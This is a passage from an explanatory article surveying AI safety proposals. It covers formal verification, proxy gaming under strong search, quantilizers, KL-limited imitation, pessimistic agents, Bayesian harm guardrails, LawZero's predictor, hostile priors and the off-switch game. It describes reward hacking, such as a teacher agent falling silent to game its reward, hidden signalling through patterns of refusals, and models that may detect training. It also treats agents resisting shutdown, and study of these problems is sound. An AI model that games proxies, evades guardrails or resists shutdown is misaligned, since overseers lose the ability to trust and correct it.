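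Ammann says that this is too hard at present, though perhaps not for long if AI speeds up biology. Even if it worked, it wouldn't prove the sequence harmless. The sequence might still code for a toxin or damage crops, and Dickson mentions that someone could insert it into human DNA with gene-editing tools.

Buyers would also need to know that the proof applies to the machine in front of them. Dickson doubts that they could check this without taking the machine apart, and users of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular device, but concedes that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

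### Does known physics supply the models?

Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics, arguing that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything that happens in ordinary life. He says they hold at energies up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than 10, and that an adversary would find it very hard to produce conditions outside that range.

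Sceptics reply that knowing the laws of physics doesn't always make it possible to calculate with them. Nobody could work out from particle physics alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use one set of approximations for optical fibres and another for friction, and adjust both to measurements. Confidence in such a model comes largely from experiments, so a proof that relies on the model inherits any errors the experiments missed.

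Omohundro has a better argument, which is that a proof need not simulate anything. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, whose position $x$ obeys $m\,\ddot{x} = -kx$. Its energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, and the rate at which the energy changes is

$$\dot{E} = \dot{x}\,(m\ddot{x} + kx) = 0.$$

The energy E of a mass on a frictionless spring of stiffness k stays constant, so the mass never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre. This proof takes two lines of algebra and covers all future time, which no simulation could do. Similar arguments sometimes work for power grids and aircraft, but nobody knows of a quantity that would bound the harm a virus does to an immune system or a conversation does to a person's judgement.

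### How wrong is a learned model?

If an agent learns its world model from data, the guarantee depends on a good estimate of the model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* explains that current estimates often assume that the data keep coming from the same situations, or that the agent has already explored everything.

The paper's example is a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse by using the main corridor. It then identifies a rarely used shortcut as the better route. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 998 of 1,000 recorded trips used the corridor, where the model is wrong on 0.1% of trips, and 2 used the shortcut, where it is wrong on 30%. The average error is

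$$\frac{998 \times 0.001 + 2 \times 0.3}{1000} \approx 0.0016,$$

or 0.16%. Once the robot takes the shortcut every time, the error is 30%. The estimate was correct for the robot's old behaviour, but the robot used the model to choose a new one.

The paper proposes estimating the error separately for each part of the environment and updating those estimates as data arrive. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot knew more about it. A related method keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a policy change only if it is an improvement in all of them. That method works for small problems with plenty of recorded data but does not yet scale to general ones. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the combined system.

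### When the agent talks to people

The warehouse proof treated the worker as a body with a top speed. If an agent talks to people, they might do whatever it asks. A model that allows every possible reaction is still sound, but the verifier could then approve almost no messages.

Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A user might post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the people building the model would not know whose minds to include. Ammann does not contest this. The post excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

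For a very capable system that might manipulate its users, Ammann suggests limiting how much it can communicate. Suppose a task has exactly one correct solution, and the system must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other exists. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. Over 20 such tasks, it could produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, patterns of answers and refusals. A commenter on the post adds that the time the system takes to answer could carry more information. Nobody knows how many bits are safe, and few valuable tasks, such as writing a report, have only one correct solution.

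Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe narrow, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but powerful general AI when they explain why the approach matters. The talk adds that explicit, verified software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some risk will remain outside the verified part. Ammann answers that many narrow applications together reduce risk, because a rogue person or AI system could do less damage if software, power and water supplies were secure. That is a good reason to do the work, but the work makes the agent's surroundings more robust and proves little about the agent itself, much like ARIA's revised programme.

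### Why harm resists definition

A verifier with a perfect world model would still need a definition of harm. If the specification defines harm as leaving a person worse off than before, painful surgery is harmful until the patient recovers, and letting someone miss out on a cure is never harmful if their condition stays the same. If it instead defines harm as leaving a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, an agent does almost no harm by deleting a customer's files one second before a failing disk would have destroyed them. Both definitions also need a common scale for health, money and privacy, and a decision about whose losses count.

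Misinformation is no easier to define. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears in the wrong context, so a rule against false content would let it through.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits of safety by specification are fundamental and not merely practical. One argument is that even simplified versions of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Because this result concerns the hardest cases, Omohundro's advice to build systems that are easy to check may still work, but the result suggests that one cannot expect to verify an arbitrary system after it is built.

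Ammann prefers not to define harm in general. A specification can instead list the conditions a system must avoid in one setting, such as exceeding the battery cable's load limit, and a separate requirement can describe the task. Such a limit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

### A good proxy under a strong search

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop being useful when it becomes a target. Suppose a company wants its refund agent to wrong as few customers as possible, and measures this by counting complaints. In 999 of every 1,000 possible plans, the company receives one complaint for every two customers wronged, and always at least one. The remaining plan hides the complaint form, so it produces no complaints even though it wrongs 80 customers. An agent that minimizes complaints would choose that plan.

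The agent examines $n$ plans at random and picks the one with the fewest complaints. It therefore hides the form whenever at least one of those plans would hide it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Plans examined | Chance that the agent hides the form |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The proxy is accurate for 99.9% of plans. A weak search will probably never find the flaw, but a strong search almost always will.

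Turning the target into a limit doesn't solve the problem. If the specification allows at most five complaints a month, a verifier will correctly certify a plan that hides the complaint form. If wronging customers also saves money, an agent that minimises costs will tend to find that plan.

Engineering rules have the same weakness. Omohundro proposes writing the rules for safe bridges in Lean, so that an AI system can prove its design follows them. Critics reply that those rules produce safe bridges when engineers want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every written rule and still build a bridge that collapses. Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, which requires someone to specify that class.

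### What people's choices do not reveal

If people cannot write down what they value, an agent might infer it from their behaviour. It would look for a *reward function* (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that explains the choices it has observed, but usually many such functions fit.

Suppose the data show drivers stopping at red lights, and every junction in the data has a camera. One reward function gives a large penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Another gives a large penalty for a fine and none for hitting anyone. Both fit the data, but they make different predictions for a junction without a camera. More varied data would settle this question, but an agent that makes unusual plans will keep reaching situations in which nobody has observed what a person would choose.

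Another ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, because behaviour depends on how people choose as well as on what they want. Let $p$ be a procedure that picks the option with the highest reward, and let $q$ pick the one with the lowest. For any reward function $R$,

$$p(R) = q(-R).$$

A person who skilfully pursues $R$ therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. The second explanation is absurd, but the observed behaviour does not rule it out. People reject it because they already assume that others are reasonably competent. Real people do make mistakes, so the agent needs a more detailed assumption about which choices are mistakes, and it cannot learn this from the choices alone.

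The developers could keep several reward functions and require a plan to be acceptable under all of them. A plan that stops at every red light passes under both explanations of the drivers. But if a plan needs a positive score to be acceptable, no plan can pass when both $R$ and $-R$ are on the list, so somebody has to decide which explanations are too implausible to keep.

### From plain language to formal rules

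A more direct approach is to let people state their requirements in ordinary language and have an AI model translate them. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would help with models of the world and specifications. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since confirmed the prediction about proofs. But Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. The models were translating into a standard language for planning problems, which describes what each action requires and changes.

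Many faulty translations are grammatically valid, so software accepts them without complaint. Take the requirement that an agent must log in before it reads any data. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, a correct version is

$$\neg\,\text{read}\ \ \mathsf{W}\ \ \text{login},$$

which says that no reading happens until a login has happened. A translator might instead produce

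$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{login} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{read}),$$

which says that every login is eventually followed by reading. The second formula contains the same events and looks just as official. An agent that reads everything and never logs in satisfies it, and a verifier would certify that agent.

The figures come from a single benchmark, and newer models may do better. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims, most of which rest on one or two studies. Only 8 of their 38 studies were mainly about specification, compared with 15 about verification. Even if accuracy rose to 95%, a policy of 50 rules would have only about an 8% chance ($0.95^{50}$) of being translated without a mistake, assuming errors were independent.

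Checking can catch some of these errors. *Foundation World Models* describes a loop in which a language model proposes rules and a program that represents the environment, a verifier checks for contradictions, and the language model revises its work. This would expose two rules that cannot both hold, but not the faulty login rule, which is consistent and easy to satisfy. In the paper's warehouse example, the language model also rewrites the specification when a corridor is blocked. That helps the robot adapt, but a system allowed to revise its own rules could remove one that protects people. Ammann would keep human experts responsible for the rules, with help from tools like those ARIA is funding.

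### What can be stated exactly

Some useful properties can be stated without defining harm, for example that two machines never run at the same time, that a training run uses no more than a set amount of computation, or that a synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list. Each involves events that hardware or software can register. These properties may be hard to enforce, but people can agree on what would violate them.

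Other properties look exact but contain a word that is hard to define formally. "The drone stays 10 metres away from every person" is easy to write in a world model where people are points with known positions. The real drone uses a neural network to find people in camera images, and no formula defines which patterns of pixels are a person. The proof can cover only the people the network detects, unless someone also bounds how often it misses one.

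Honesty is even harder to specify. A rule that the agent never outputs a false sentence requires a reliable list of truths, and it permits statements that are true but misleading. A rule that the agent never asserts what it believes to be false requires a way to identify beliefs inside a neural network, and no existing method is reliable enough to support a proof. A rule that the agent never leaves the listener with a false belief requires a model of the listener, and it would forbid telling the truth to someone who is likely to misunderstand it. Logicians can write all three rules in symbols, but a verifier couldn't use them because nobody can yet specify how to tell what a real network believes or whether a statement would mislead a real listener.

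## Can caution in the face of uncertainty be turned into a guarantee?

Critics of formal verification doubt that anyone can write down an accurate world model and a definition of harm. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that don't require a complete version of either. Their designs keep an agent close to behavior that people already trust, or make it act on the most worrying explanation that fits its observations. These designs address uncertainty about the consequences of actions, while others were inspired by uncertainty about what people want.

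### Choosing at random from the best few

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the simplest of these designs, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with Taylor's example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If it searches for the most profitable plan, it may well find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer starts instead from a *base distribution*, a trusted source of actions, such as the trades a careful human broker might make. It ranks those trades by expected profit, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the broker would choose each.

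Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the broker chooses action $a$. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for the quantilizer's own distribution $Q$. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the broker. If $h(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and harm is never negative, then

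$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h].$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the broker's, even if nobody defines $h$. Suppose the broker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a trade that causes a crash. With $q = 0.01$, the agent's chance is at most 100 times that, or 1 in 100. It reaches this limit only if every crash-causing trade is among the most profitable 1%. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A 1% risk of a crash is still unacceptable, so the broker's risk would have to be far lower than the risk people will accept from the agent.

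Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap of $1/q$ has a higher expected profit, as the post *when to use quantilization* explains. Expected profit under the cap is highest when the best action gets as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

The guarantee depends on the condition that harm is never negative. Suppose half of the broker's trades raise the risk of a crash by one point and the other half lower it by the same amount, so that the average effect is zero. If the risky half is more profitable, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ raises the risk every time.

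The bound also weakens quickly when the agent makes many choices. If a crash requires a particular sequence of $n$ trades, an agent that quantilizes at each step can make that sequence up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely. The table shows the result for $q = 0.5$ and a base risk of 1 in 10,000 for the whole sequence.

| Number of choices | Largest increase in risk | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.02% |
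| 5 | 32 times | 0.32% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | about 10% |
| 14 | 16,384 times | none |

To keep the total increase to a factor of 100 over ten choices, $q$ would have to be about 0.63, so the agent would discard only the worst 37% of trades each time. If it instead chose a whole plan at once, the factor $1/q$ would apply only once, but the agent would need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

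*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes would reduce its performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied quantilizing agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, but left open how an agent could set its own threshold. Demski and Garrabrant ask the more basic question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

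### Why an imitation of a careful person may not be careful

One answer is to learn the distribution from people. Developers already do something similar with language models. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure the distance by the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

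where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ the original one. If the original takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is at exactly the same distance from its base distribution.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small distance (KL divergence) from an imitation of a person does not guarantee a small distance from the person. Suppose a person never sends money to strangers, but the imitation gives this a probability of 1% because it has seen too little data to rule it out. An agent that always sends the money is then only 4.6 nats from the imitation on each such choice.

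Their main result concerns an ideal imitator that learns by Bayes' rule. The imitator starts with a *prior*, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*. If two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the person does something to which one assigned 80% and the other 20%, their posterior probabilities are 80% and 20%.

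In this case the hypotheses are programs that might describe how the person acts, and a program of $\ell$ bits has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. For any program that imitates the person well, there is a slightly longer one that does exactly the same until some event happens for the first time, such as a request in a new language, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Because the two programs have agreed so far, the data do not change their relative weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the weight of the original. An agent trained for reward can wait for the event and then act as the longer program would, which adds 20 bits of divergence once and almost none afterwards.

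In general, the agent can get as close as it likes to the highest expected reward at a cost, in bits, of roughly

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward rule, $E$ is the new event, $v$ is the expected reward that the agent aims for, $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. With more data, the simplest events are no longer new, so $E$ has to become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

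They also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model that was nearly state of the art. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited its divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, and staying silent after that added little. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behavior that the original model would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. In 89% of comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcript above that of the agent with the limit of 20.

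The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show. It does not test the claim that the most rewarding strategies are simple, because a silent teacher is not a catastrophe and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator of a person, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of that person gives it. If three plausible models give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is the true one, an AI that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. However, nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and no leading language model is trained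 this way.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can apply the same kind of pessimism to its beliefs about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that selects its world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

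Suppose such an agent runs a farm and considers a new pesticide. One model, with 60% of the posterior, predicts a reward of 0.9. Another, with 36%, predicts 0.7. The third, with 4%, predicts that the pesticide permanently ruins the farm, giving a reward of 0. The old pesticide earns 0.6 in all three. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent needs to consider only the first two models, so the worst case for the new pesticide is 0.7 and the agent uses it. With $\beta = 0.97$, the agent must also consider the third model, so the worst case falls to 0 and the agent keeps the old pesticide.

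An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent hands a decision to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better by more than a randomly chosen margin, or when every option has a worst case of zero.

The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not happened yet. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

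the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor still might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. The proof introduces a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of this second model divided by that of the true one. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the second model in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. This is the trick that defeated the imitation design, a program that changes its behavior after a new event, but here it protects people.

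The designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent, but they do have to choose $\beta$, which may need to be extremely high. If $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.999999$. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and the model with zero reward after $E$, that a program can recognize $E$ within set limits of time and memory, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It also covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor has poisoned a river once, the theorem no longer applies to the agent doing so.

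Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. In one example, the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much as tails, and the agent learns to favor heads. These results hold in the long run and do not establish how long the agent will take to become useful.

### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

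In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a guardrail that can check any agent's actions. They ask the reader to imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Suppose four of the five members put the risk of an action at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 40%. The average is about 8%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 10% limit would allow the action. But the fifth member may be right. The highest estimate, 40%, is at least as high as the correct member's, whoever that is.

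Some theories are too implausible to deserve a seat on the committee. The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Call the resulting set $S_\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action,

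$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

The data need not be independent, so the bound covers an agent whose choices affect what it observes. A simpler version for independent data holds only after an unknown number of observations.

The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten hidden bits determine what the arms pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode, so profit conflicts with safety. The agent chose up to 25 times per game, over 10,000 games. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories, sometimes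 better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because an agent that takes such a risk 25 times survives only about 7% of the time. The results depended heavily on $\alpha$, and they give little evidence that the cautious bound works better in practice than an average.

The guardrail needs data about harm, though not a written definition of it, and records can be wrong. While the recording system works, no data can distinguish the theory that a signal means "harm occurred" from the theory that it means "someone recorded harm". With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are likely to stay in the set. If the first theory also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

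### A predictor without goals

The harm bound assumes a system that calculates honest probabilities. Language models learn to imitate people and then to win their approval, and Bengio worries that both steps can give a model hidden goals. In 2025 Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts what will happen but has no preference about it. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, that June with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero describes a generator that supplies creative ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. It expects the system to act as a guardrail for other AI agents and to help scientists form hypotheses.

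LawZero plans to rewrite the training data so that a sentence such as "this drug is safe" becomes a record that a certain company claimed the drug is safe. The predictor treats whether the drug is actually safe as a separate unknown, which it estimates because the answer helps explain what different people wrote. Users can then ask how likely the drug is to be safe, rather than what people would say about it.

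Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose a predictor's forecast of a bank run frightens customers into causing one. If developers kept whichever version had the most forecasts come true after publication, they would favor versions that bring about what they predict. Under LawZero's design, developers may compare versions only on a fixed set of past data.

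Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound on the chance that such training produces a dangerous predictor. In their design, a guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. A predictor is dangerous if using it raises the odds of that harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

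$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \cdot R.$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short, because a share that is at most $C \cdot R$ in every band is also at most $C \cdot R$ overall. The hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, which the paper argues but does not prove.

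They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be far larger. If one predictor in a hundred misread every message that used a certain kind of phrase, for example, $R$ could be as high as 1%.

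They argue that $C$ is small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. Nobody can currently calculate $C$ or $R$ directly. They propose searching for dangerous predictors within a band, which could refute the claim that $R$ is small but could not confirm it.

Another LawZero study, of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gives some reason to run such tests. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique developers use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently later, though the study does not show that any model does this.

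LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Safety may still reduce usefulness, because the guardrail withholds answers. According to the announcement, the argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

### When the true theory is missing

Both Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the 2024 harm bound require the true theory to have some prior probability. Suppose an agent considers only two theories of a storage tank, one with a 0.1% chance of a burst at each use and the other with a 1% chance. The tank is actually corroding and will burst at about its thousandth use. After 900 uses without trouble, the evidence strongly favors the 0.1% theory, and even the more cautious theory puts the risk at only 1% when the tank is about to burst. Bengio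 and colleagues explain that, with independent data, the posterior settles on the available theories closest to the truth. The closest theories are those that best predict the data, which may contain no examples of the harm.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can avoid this by considering every world that a computer program could simulate, but no real computer could work through them all. The 2026 safety case measures danger by the exact posterior and treats whether that posterior identifies the relevant hazards as a separate question. A quantilizer needs no theory of harm, but its bound depends on the risk in the base distribution, which people may have underestimated.

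### The cost of considering everything

The gambling experiment had 1,024 theories, so a program could check them all. With 100 hidden bits instead of ten, there would be about $10^{30}$, too many to check. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the posterior and to find the most cautious plausible theory. This creates an implementation gap, because the proofs cover the exact calculation and not the networks' estimates. An agent that searches for permitted actions may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates, much as the refund agent found the plan that hid the complaint form. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible theories, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

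A longer list of theories also makes the agent more cautious. For any harmless action that nobody has tried, such as painting a barn blue, there is a theory that fits all the data and predicts disaster. If that theory is simple enough, it stays on the list, and the agent has to leave the action to its mentor the first time. The mentor can rule out such theories only gradually, by trying the actions one at a time.

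Refusing to act is not always safe. The 2026 guardrail compares each answer with giving no answer, on the assumption that silence is the cautious choice. For an autopilot in a storm, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis and that an agent would need a conservative fallback action.

### Could the simplest explanations be hostile?

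In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger problem with priors that favor short programs. The *universal prior* gives every program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions, and arrange for their universe to produce the data that person has seen. The program simulating their universe would predict correctly for years, then give a false answer when doing so served the beings' aims.

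The risk depends largely on whether such a program could be shorter than an honest one. An honest program has to specify the laws of physics and the exact place in the universe where the data come from. The hostile program also needs laws of physics, but the beings inside it can work out which data to imitate. If the honest program takes 500 bits and the hostile one 490, the hostile one starts with $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times the weight. That ratio stays the same as long as both programs predict the data equally well.

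One reply is that the beings would have too many possible targets to imitate them all, so specifying any one of them would use up the bits they had saved. Christiano assumes that they would concentrate on the most important decisions, and nobody knows how to calculate which effect is larger. Another reply is that no real predictor could run such a program, because simulating a universe takes far too long. A prior could also penalize slow programs, though an exact simulation of our world would be slow too.

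The switching programs that Cohen and colleagues describe raise a similar worry without any simulated beings. Each is longer than the program it copies, so it starts with less weight, but no data can rule it out before it switches.

The 2024 harm bound offers some protection because it uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set. A hostile theory therefore cannot lower the result while the true theory remains in the set. But if a hostile theory starts with a thousand times the weight of the true one, the true theory has a prior probability of at most about 0.001. Keeping it in the set with 95% confidence then requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. An $\alpha$ that small admits many other theories, and a hostile one that exaggerates harm could stop the agent from doing anything.

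In 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered a related case, in which a predictor attributes its data to a hidden malicious agent. They replied that a dangerous predictor would have to give this explanation more weight than the exact posterior does, across many answers, and that such predictors are rare. This reply works if the predictor departs from the exact posterior. But if the exact posterior itself favors the hostile explanation, a perfectly trained predictor will favor it too. The theorem would not reveal the problem, because it defines dangerous predictors using the same posterior.

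## Will an agent that is unsure what people want let itself be switched off?

If an agent goes wrong despite cautious learning, people will want to switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility* is an agent's readiness to accept correction or shutdown without resisting it, manipulating people or seeking the shutdown itself. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed to make agents corrigible by making them unsure what people want. If such an agent's only aim is to give people what they want, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the agent is about to make a mistake.

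### An agent that has to learn its own goal

The underlying model comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and an agent play a game in which both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a_H$ and $a_A$ are their actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the agent starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. An agent that sees someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the principles behind them: the agent's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain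 what they are, and human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Because the human and the agent share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the agent. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. The human makes two items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human working alone would make two staples. An agent that saw this, and began with no idea of the values, would conclude only that staples are worth more and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 in total. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the agent infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

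### Three moves and an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, applies this model to shutdown. An agent is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the agent does not. The agent can act without waiting for the human, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields $U$, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

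Suppose the action's value $U$ is +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$ on average, the same as switching off. A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.2$ on average, and the agent therefore waits.

The theorem covers any belief the agent might have about $U$. With a perfectly rational human, waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and

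$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. If the agent thinks that $U$ could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\},$$

which is 1.2 in the example.

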